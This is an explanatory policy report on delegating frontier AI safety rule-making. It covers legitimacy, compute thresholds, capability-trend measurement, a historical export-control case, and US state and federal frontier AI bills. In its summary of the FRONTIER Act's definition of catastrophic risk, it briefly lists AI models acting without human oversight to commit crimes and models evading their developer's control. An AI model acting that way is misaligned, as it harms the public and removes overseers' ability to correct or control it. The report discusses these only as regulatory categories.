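# How democracies can delegate fast-moving AI safety standard-setting without losing legitimacy

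## What is being delegated, and what would make it legitimate?

Delegation is a legislature's grant of power to another body to make, fill in or update binding rules. Modern government depends on it. A parliament may require aircraft to be safe but leave engineers at an aviation agency to work out how much load a wing has to bear. Lawmakers now face a similar choice over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer research-level science questions and work through long tasks on their own. Several governments want rules against the worst accidents and misuses of these models, but the technology changes faster than legislatures usually act. Lawmakers can still write the rules into statute, or they can hand parts of the work to an expert agency, a standards body (an organisation, usually private, whose members write technical standards by agreement)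 or private firms that check developers' work.

Democracies that delegate standard-setting risk losing legitimacy, which gives people reason to accept a rule as binding even if they would have chosen a different one. How much legitimacy they could lose depends a good deal on which part of the rule they delegate.

### One rule in six layers

Suppose a legislature wants the rule "test models for help with biological weapons before release". Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, have proposed something close to it. Their bill would make developers of the most powerful models submit them to a Department of Energy programme for testing before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The imagined rule is short, but it contains at least six decisions.

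| Layer | Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What harm should the rule prevent? | Models giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon |
| Coverage | Whose models? | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Duty | What must developers do? | Test before release, and hold back a model that fails |
| Risk threshold | How much danger is too much? | A stated limit on the added chance of a mass-casualty attack |
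| Test method | How does anyone find out? | Trials comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't |
| Emergency power | Who can act if a released model proves dangerous? | An official who may order its withdrawal |

A compute threshold determines coverage. It is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. An operation is a single arithmetic step, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can verify it. Its weakness is that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms may produce a dangerous model with less computation than the threshold.

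### What binds whom

Each layer can sit in any of four kinds of text. A statute comes from the legislature and binds the companies it covers, along with the agencies that apply it. A regulation comes from an agency using power that a statute gave it. It binds companies just as firmly, but the agency must stay inside its grant, and courts can strike a regulation down on grounds that would not touch a statute. (How much a legislature may hand over at all is a constitutional question of its own.)

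Technical standards are agreed ways of doing something, such as running a safety test. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, stress that standards are voluntary unless a statute, regulation or contract makes them compulsory. Guidance is a published account of how to comply. It is not binding, but a company that departs from it may have more to explain.

In practice, voluntary standards can be close to compulsory. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how. Signing the Code is optional, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the reward for signing as a presumption of compliance with the Act. The Code itself states, however, that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Meta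 declined to sign but is still bound by the Act. Europe's harmonised standards, which the EU commissions from standards bodies, work in a similar way. Unver argues in *From Technocracy to Democracy* that they have regulatory force in practice, though not formally.

Lawmakers have already divided the layers among these texts, most clearly for coverage. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), fixes the 10^26 figure in the statute. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from the same figure and would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise it by regulation, but not lower it. The bill went to committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The EU threshold is 10^25, one-tenth of the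 American figure. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, the Commission can amend that threshold through a delegated act, the European counterpart of a regulation, and can designate a model that falls below it.

The goal usually stays in the statute. SB 53 targets "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. One way the statute lists for this to happen is a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Guidance could state the same goal, but no company would have to pursue it.

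The European statute requires developers to test their models but doesn't specify how. *Article 55*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which someone other than the legislature has to supply. A standards body could write the protocols, or an agency could set them by regulation. For the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act would instead have private verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would judge those plans when deciding whether to license the verifiers.

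Requiring developers to report an emergency is different from empowering an agency to act on one. SB 53 gives a developer 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority after discovering an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An agency would ordinarily need a statute to order a model's withdrawal; through guidance, it could only request one. Once a statute granted that power, a regulation could set out the procedure and a technical standard could specify how to shut a model down safely.

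Risk thresholds are the layer that matters most to the public, and at present, if an agency or standards body doesn't set them, the developer often does. SB 53 requires each large developer to define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, publish them in a safety framework and comply with that framework. The framework is legally binding only on the company that wrote it, and the company may rewrite it if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The European code also leaves signatories to write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

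### Three tests of legitimacy

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) writes in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* that an argument for democratic legitimacy must establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions even when they conflict with one's own preferences. He finds two such arguments in Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Under *input* legitimacy, or government by the people, a rule deserves obedience because it expresses the preferences of those it binds. Under *output* legitimacy, or government for the people, it deserves obedience because it solves problems that individuals and markets cannot, and serves the common interest over that of office holders and their clients.

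Vivien Schmidt adds throughput, the process between input and output. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by its accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. By accountability they mean that decision-makers give information about what they did, others question it, and misconduct can bring sanctions. Scholars often let good results make up for thin participation, or the reverse. Schmidt and Wood hold that good process cannot make up for poor results or thin participation, but that bad process can discredit even good results and broad participation.

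A legislature does best on input, because voters choose its members and can remove them. Its process is usually public, though not always careful. It struggles with output on a subject like AI safety, because passing a statute takes more steps than making a regulation, and legislators' offices cover too many subjects to know any of them deeply.

An agency gets its input legitimacy indirectly, from voters who elect the legislature that grants its power and, in many systems, the leader who appoints its head. Because that link is long, much of the agency's legitimacy depends on process. In the United States, for example, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers them. Its claim to output legitimacy is that it can hire specialists and revise a numerical standard without a new statute.

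Standards bodies are barely accountable to voters. Their members may be engineers, companies, academics or campaigners, and they answer to whoever sent them. Their processes vary widely, and Mueller and Yoo describe some bodies that bring in civil society and others that are mostly corporate consortia. The case for their output legitimacy can be strong because the people who build the technology take part, but Scharpf's remarks on consensus also apply here. Agreement among everyone affected gives a standard strong input legitimacy, but seeking it can prevent any effective solution when preferences conflict.

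Output is also unusually hard to judge for catastrophic risk. An agency that sets bus timetables soon learns whether they work, but ten quiet years are weak evidence about a rule meant to prevent an attack that might happen once in fifty years. Schmidt and Wood regard process as indispensable where results are indeterminate in the short term, as they are in this field.

### The case for delegating and the case against

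Heavy delegation is normal in democracies. In *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, Moravcsik and Sangiovanni cite Scharpf's observation that all advanced democracies delegate constitutional adjudication, central banking, criminal prosecution and technical administration. Legislators have a further reason to delegate with frontier AI, because few of them could design a test for biological-weapons capability or would notice when it had stopped working.

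Mueller and Yoo favor private standards because they draw on this kind of expertise, can be set quickly, and cross borders easily. They concede that standards can suffer from a democratic deficit and industry influence, but reply that the fair comparison is with governments as they actually are, and that mechanisms of democratic accountability often slow decisions down. Their argument is serious, but it is strongest for layers where speed matters. A test method may need revising every few months, but it is harder to see why a society's tolerance for mass death would need to change that often.

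Consistency is another reason to have a common rule-maker. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three developers' approaches to cyberattack thresholds. OpenAI's threshold depended on what a model could do and Google DeepMind's on how much extra harm to expect, while Anthropic's framework of February 2026 had no threshold. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. A company with a strict threshold then has reason to loosen it, because a competitor can claim similar commitments with a weaker one. A statute could also set a common minimum, but somebody would have to keep it up to date, which is the argument for delegating the job.

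But experts may settle political questions and present their decisions as purely technical. Unver finds that under the AI Act, decisions about acceptable risk and trade-offs in fairness largely happen inside expert processes, where ethical choices become matters of technical compliance. A citizen who objects to a level of risk would find it much harder to challenge a clause in a testing standard than to argue with a minister, even after finding the clause and being able to read it.

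Capture makes the problem worse. An industry captures its regulator when it bends the regulator towards the industry's own interests, which it can do without bribery. Companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models and can pay them to sit on committees for years. Furendal reports in *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* that more than half the members of the joint committee turning the AI Act into standards represent corporate interests, including Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei. This majority gives companies an opportunity to shape the standards but doesn't prove that they do, since corporate members may disagree with one another. If they do agree on something that suits them all, the public can't vote them out.

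Furendal accepts delegation to experts provided that they are free of undue influence from vested interests, they reason soundly from an inclusive body of expertise, and democratic accountability balances their technical authority. The last condition requires some idea of which questions are technical.

### Measuring danger and deciding how much to accept

Risk managers already separate the two activities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a sequence in which an organisation sets criteria for how much risk is acceptable, identifies and analyses the risks, and then compares the results with the criteria.

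Measuring a capability belongs to the analysis. An experiment can test whether novices design a working laboratory procedure more often with the model than with a search engine, and a better experiment can show that an earlier one was wrong. Measurement alone can't settle the criteria, because two people might agree that releasing a model adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands and still disagree about releasing it. One may care more about the medical research the model would speed up, while the other may object to imposing any such risk on people who never agreed to it.

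Current law mostly leaves this judgement open. SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion define how bad an event must be, but "foreseeable and material" does not specify how likely it may be. Under the FRONTIER Act, risk mitigation would be acceptable if it ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Somebody would have to judge how many lives at risk a given benefit is worth, and private verifiers would be among those making the assessment.

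*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the public should set the acceptable failure rate and standards bodies should then translate it into technical requirements. Engineers cannot set the rate, it argues, and developers should not certify it for themselves. Its precedent is aviation's 10^-9 standard, roughly one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The precedent is awkward because, by the paper's own account, expert consensus produced that figure. Aviation also had a record of accidents to learn from, which many uses of AI lack. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours regulators as the most legitimate actors to define such thresholds, but warns that risk estimates are too poor to be the sole basis for release decisions. It is unclear whether developers consult the public or regulators about what level of risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety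 Frameworks* (2025) gave one company zero for its process of defining risk tolerance, having found no evidence that it had done so.

The line between measurement and judgement blurs once anyone tries to put numbers on it. For each route of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply three quantities:

E[H] = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The model's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed across all routes. With invented figures, 100 attempts a year at a 1% success rate and $10 million per success give an expected harm of $10 million. If a model raises the success rate to 3%, it adds $20 million.

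Calculating a cap on harm is easy once someone has decided what counts as harm. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, which includes spending on defence but excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which they treat as a lower bound. If a regulator capped a model's added harm at 1% of existing cybercrime, the cap would be $5 billion using the first figure and $166 million using the second. The public might never notice this thirtyfold difference, because it would be in a technical annex.

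Test design raises similar difficulties. A pass mark that catches nearly every dangerous model will also hold back some harmless ones. Statisticians can calculate this trade-off but cannot say which mistake is worse. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any numerical limit. A rule-maker must still choose whether to allow release until someone shows that a model is dangerous or withhold it until the developer shows that it is safe. The European code leans towards caution, since its signatories recognise the precautionary principle as important where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment.

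## How fast do AI safety rules go out of date?

A safety rule is out of date once it misses dangers it was meant to catch. How soon that happens depends on how fast AI advances and how long the rule takes to change. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI is advancing. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

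METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon may well finish a ten-hour task in minutes. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks with checkable answers.

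If that pace held for t months, the horizon would grow by a factor of

2^(t / 3.6)

That is about 3-fold in 6 months, which is about the quickest that US agencies expect to make a rule. It is about 32-fold in 18 months and over 3,000-fold in 42 months, the average times that two of these agencies take to make one.

### Why the arithmetic is not a forecast

A 3,000-fold increase from 27 hours would mean tasks of more than 80,000 hours, or about forty years of full-time work. Nobody could time a person doing a task that long, so the measure would become unusable well before that point.

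The pace also changes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of around seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, 42 months would bring 64-fold growth, about a fiftieth of the other figure. The pace could also increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. This was probably in large part because AI was helping with the research.

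Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't mean doubling its capability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that it changed by less than 10% after allowing for errors in the human timings. However, a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

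The biggest gap is between METR's tasks and all other tasks. Computers can check most of the answers to METR's tasks, which also makes such tasks easy to train on. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

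The 3,000-fold figure shows how far a fixed rule can fall behind exponential growth, but it doesn't predict how dangerous models will be in 2030. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, the old pace, it would grow about sixfold in the 18 months an agency spent on a rule.

### How long each kind of rule takes

The agency figures below come from *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, Institute for Law & AI, 2023). In White House review, the President's budget office checks an agency's significant rules. Executive Order 12866 allows 90 days for this, with extensions. The figure for consensus standards is how long ISO, the international standards body, usually takes.

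| Route | Time | Growth in horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US statute | No set time; a bill lapses when its two-year Congress ends | About 100-fold in two years | 11-fold in two years |
| US agency rule, range of estimates | 6 months to over 4 years | 3-fold to over 10,000-fold | 2-fold to over 115-fold |
| Department of Transportation, average | 1.5 years | 32-fold | 6-fold |
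| Food and Drug Administration, average | 3.5 years | Over 3,000-fold | 64-fold |
| White House review | 90 days, extendable | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Consensus standard (ISO) | About 3 years | About 1,000-fold | 35-fold |

The rows are not strictly comparable. An agency's total normally includes White House review, and the two years for a statute is a limit on each attempt. Most bills never pass, and a proposal may be reintroduced in several Congresses. But Congress can also act very quickly, as when it passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. Agency timelines also vary, and Van Arsdale and Frazier expect that a small change, such as adding to a list of regulated models, might take less time than a full rule.

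Private standards don't look especially fast. Three years is twice the Department of Transportation's average, and the European bodies writing standards for the AI Act have missed their deadlines. This weakens the argument that standards bodies should do the job because they move quickly. A smaller group of companies can agree on a standard sooner, but with the consent of fewer people. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that both government regulators and conventional standard-setting are too slow, and proposes that the government authorise competing private bodies instead.

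A law can become outdated before it takes effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models to a text designed around specific uses.

### The supercomputer threshold

In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export computers above a set speed to countries such as China and Russia, whose governments might use them to design weapons. Speed was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that the threshold rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994. In 1996 the government set it at 7,000 for civilian buyers in China and Russia. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 limit would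 have covered many ordinary office machines.

Presidents repeatedly raised the threshold, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, counted seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002, when it reached 190,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) puts the total increase at nearly a thousandfold over eight years, or one doubling roughly every ten months, which is fast for a legal rule.

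The threshold still failed, because buyers could get around it by linking many cheap machines, none of which needed a licence, into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes clusters of readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the licence threshold was 28,000. A research centre in India, one of the countries under the controls, had built a cluster. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure. An advisory committee to the Commerce Department looked at three alternatives, but none solved the clustering problem.

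Changing the metric took far longer than changing the threshold. A study for the Commerce and Defense departments concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. The countries that coordinate such controls agreed on a replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought it into US regulations the following April. The new measure also became outdated, and the bureau raised its threshold in 2016.

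Fast revision was also less careful, and an agency that can change a number quickly may end up relying on whatever forecast is available. The 2002 increase began with a letter from an industry coalition, and companies told officials that servers at the new level would be widely sold early that year. When GAO contacted the ten manufacturers named in the President's report, only one was making such a server. The Commerce Department said its review had been thorough, but GAO found that the President's report had not properly addressed military uses or national security, as the law required.

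Rules based on training computation can miss capable new AI models. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computation after a user asked a question. Training thresholds don't count that computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, judge that the smaller o1-mini would almost certainly have escaped the bill, though it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. They propose covering companies based on how much they spend on AI research or computing, a criterion that should go out of date less quickly than a description of a model.

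### What ages and what lasts

A compute threshold can miss dangerous models as algorithms improve, but it can also catch too many models. As computing gets cheaper, smaller firms cross the threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier. Even so, the American figure has hardly changed. A federal executive order adopted 10^26 operations in October 2023 as a placeholder until the Commerce Department could write a fuller definition, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. SB 53 and the proposed FRONTIER Act still start from that number, more because a familiar figure is convenient to copy than because anyone has found that risk begins there.

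Test methods go out of date even faster, as METR's own tests show. Most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). METR released an expanded set in January 2026. By March, Cotra (2026) was calling the benchmark nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, meaning that the best models solved so much of it that their scores barely differed. METR put one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR added longer tasks again, making three versions in twenty months, about the time the Department of Transportation takes to make one rule.

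A developer can cite a model's failure on a hard test as evidence that it lacks a dangerous skill, but once every new model passes, the test can't rule that skill out. Harder tests are expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. If a regulation names a particular test, the regulator would therefore need both the legal power and the budget to replace it.

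Goals last much longer than numerical thresholds. Keeping powerful computers away from hostile weapons programmes made as much sense when the threshold was 190,000 MTOPS as when it was 195. Congress's criteria lasted too. A 1998 defence law required a President who wanted to raise the threshold to report on foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security. GAO used the same three tests to criticise the increases of 2000 and 2002, although the threshold rose almost sevenfold between the two. A duty to report a serious incident within 24 hours is also durable, because it doesn't depend on how the model works.

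Other duties are less durable than they look. A duty to test before release works best when release is a single event, but Ball notes that developers already update some models almost weekly. If a model kept learning while people used it, someone would have to decide which version the law applied to. The duty might survive, but its definition of a release would need revising.

### Acting early or late

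If safety rules go out of date quickly, that can be a reason to wait before writing them. A rule written too early may lock in a mistaken idea of the technology, and companies then build their compliance around it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the dangerous properties of frontier models are still unclear and contested, which makes it hard to regulate them directly.

MTOPS offers some support for this view. Congress wrote the measure into the 1998 defence law after the government's own commissioned study had criticised it. The law also required exporters to give advance notice of certain sales and delayed any increase in the notice threshold by six months. So when President Clinton raised the licence threshold to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, the notice threshold had to stay at 12,500 until February. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because they lacked a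 meaningful standard, but kept them because the statute required it, as McLoughlin and Fergusson recount. The House of Representatives voted down a repeal by 217 to 207 in 2003.

Whether it is better to make a rule now or wait depends partly on how fast a bad rule can be fixed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule made today has a 50% chance of being badly aimed, and that a badly aimed rule wastes $200 million a year until someone corrects it. If correction takes 3.5 years, the expected waste is $350 million. If it takes six months, the expected waste is $50 million. Suppose also that waiting a year would reveal how to write the rule properly, but would leave a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster that even a badly aimed rule would have prevented. The expected cost of waiting is then $100 million, so waiting is better if correction takes 3.5 years but not if it takes six months. Real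 lawmakers don't know any of these numbers. A badly aimed rule may also prevent nothing, which would strengthen the case for waiting.

Lawmakers also can't count on a clear warning. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. Public models had passed 24 hours by November. If a specialist's forecast for the year can look wrong within two months, a legislature that waits for specialists to agree may start too late. Loosening a rule too soon can also be hard to undo. After the United States allowed computer exports to China, it could not monitor how many of the computers were used.

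The two sides disagree less about duties to disclose than about fixed technical limits. Ball and Ramakrishnan have doubts about compute thresholds, but they think that, for now, frontier regulation should mainly help the public and policymakers understand the risks before clearly dangerous properties emerge. A duty to report incidents or publish test results can start building that understanding early, and a mistake in such a duty does less harm than a mistaken ban. A numerical limit on what a model may do needs better evidence and a quick way to change the limit if that evidence turns out to be wrong.

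## What should the statute itself decide?

A legislature that wants a number to change quickly can let another body change it, but whatever it leaves out of the statute loses the protection a statute gives. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says that passing a law takes far more political effort than making a regulation, but the resulting rule has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn.

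Decisions written into the statute gain legitimacy because legislators vote on them in public, under their own names. They are also harder to overturn in court. A company can challenge a US regulation by arguing that the agency exceeded its power, skipped a required step or reasoned badly. None of those arguments works against an act of Congress, which a court can strike down only if it violates the Constitution.

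A statute is also harder to undo than an executive order or a voluntary accord. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to submit reports, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025 without needing Congress. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that promised internal controls and independent outside auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so any of the companies can leave. That same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

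The drawback is that statutory text is hard to change, even to fix small mistakes. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act has a clause on updating its thresholds that refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 numbers its definitions instead of lettering them. The meaning is clear enough, because l is the twelfth letter and the twelfth definition is "frontier model". A committee could correct the reference in minutes while the Act is still a bill, but once it became law, the same correction would need another act of Congress.

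Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wants technical standards kept out of the statute. He worries that standards written for today's models will at best have the wrong numbers for later ones. At worst they will not apply at all, because the model itself may stop being the right thing to regulate if most of the danger comes from how customers adapt it.

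### What three states wrote into law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fixes its compute threshold and its definition of catastrophic risk in the text. It reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident that poses no imminent danger to life. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes after its annual reviews, so each change will need a new bill.

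New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

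Once figures like these are in a state's code, they ordinarily change only when the legislature amends the law. A company operating in both California and New York will have 15 days to report an incident to California and 72 hours to report it to New York, and no official can simply align the two deadlines. But state legislatures have been willing to return to the subject. In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which, Lau and colleagues report, set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

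### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began as a much larger proposal. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. That draft was nearly 300 pages long. Seven weeks later they introduced a 74-page bill that kept the part on frontier models.

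It sorts developers into three tiers. Revenue and spending include those of affiliated companies and cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model it releases; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
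| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does, and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough |

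Revenue of $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, far below New York's $500 million. The middle tier can therefore include a company that sells very little, provided it spends heavily. But a company has to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, and King points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything. Such a company would not be "very large" or, on the bill's wording, even "large". If it released nothing, it would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework. King would put a company in the top tier if it met either threshold.

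The bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses California's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute materially to the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
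- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Falling share prices do not count as property damage. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each would fall outside the definition, even though they would total $2 billion.

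The verifier's job is to judge whether a very large developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. Read as a sum, the test is

expected benefit > probability of catastrophe × harm if it happens

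Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion, which is less than the expected benefits, so the model passes. It would pass at any risk below 5%, or below 20% if the expected benefits were $200 billion. These figures are invented, but they show that the standard sets no fixed limit on risk and can legally allow a more useful model to be more dangerous.

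Congress could add to the bill a maximum probability of catastrophe that no benefit can excuse. Cost-benefit analysis is a respectable way to make regulations, and a fixed limit could block a model that would save many more lives than it endangered. But the people who gain from a model may not be the people it endangers, and the bill doesn't say how to treat an irreversible loss. Choosing the limit takes no skill in testing models, and legislators are better placed than a private verifier to defend it to voters.

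### Who could change the FRONTIER Act's rules

Only Congress could change the definition of catastrophic risk or the benefits test. That is sensible for the threshold of 50 deaths, because technical progress is no reason to revise it. But with inflation at 3% a year, the $1 billion threshold would lose about a quarter of its real value in ten years, so the definition would gradually cover smaller disasters. The bill allows for inflation when officials reconsider the revenue and spending thresholds, but not in the $1 billion threshold.

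A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would handle most other updates. This official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, with the first version due in 180 days, and review them at least once a year. The coverage thresholds would need review at least every two years. Developers would reconsider their own frameworks annually, and the verifiers would propose their own methods for assessing them.

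None of this is law. LegiScan lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July and had taken no further action by early September. In August one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill is competing for time with dozens of others that would regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027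 unless both chambers pass it first.

This record weakens King's argument that future legislation could overwrite the few passages that depend on model size or training cost, leaving the rest of the framework intact. The drafting allows this, but Congress would have to return to the subject in time.

### What would happen to the state laws

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law on the same subject. The June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it.

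The sponsors narrowed the clause. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, and could still protect children. But unlike the draft's preemption, this one has no end date.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill covers. The bill bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations", which King takes to mean new state laws. A court might have to decide whether "new" includes laws that already exist. If it does, developers could temporarily have no such obligations under state or federal law, because state enforcement would stop immediately while large developers would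 have a year to publish the frameworks required by federal law.

A single national rule would spare companies from reporting the same incident on two timetables. But if Congress chose badly, no state could do better in those three areas until Congress acted again.

### Writing a threshold that can age

SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, went through several kinds of threshold in one year. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares two versions. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a fixed number that developers could check before training. It also had a capability test, which covered a model trained with less computation if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024 on common benchmarks.

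The capability test was meant to keep the law up to date by covering more efficient models without an amendment. But it would have been harder to apply, because developers would have had to predict the performance of models that did not exist yet, and the comparison with 2024 would have become less useful as new models reached top marks on that year's benchmarks.

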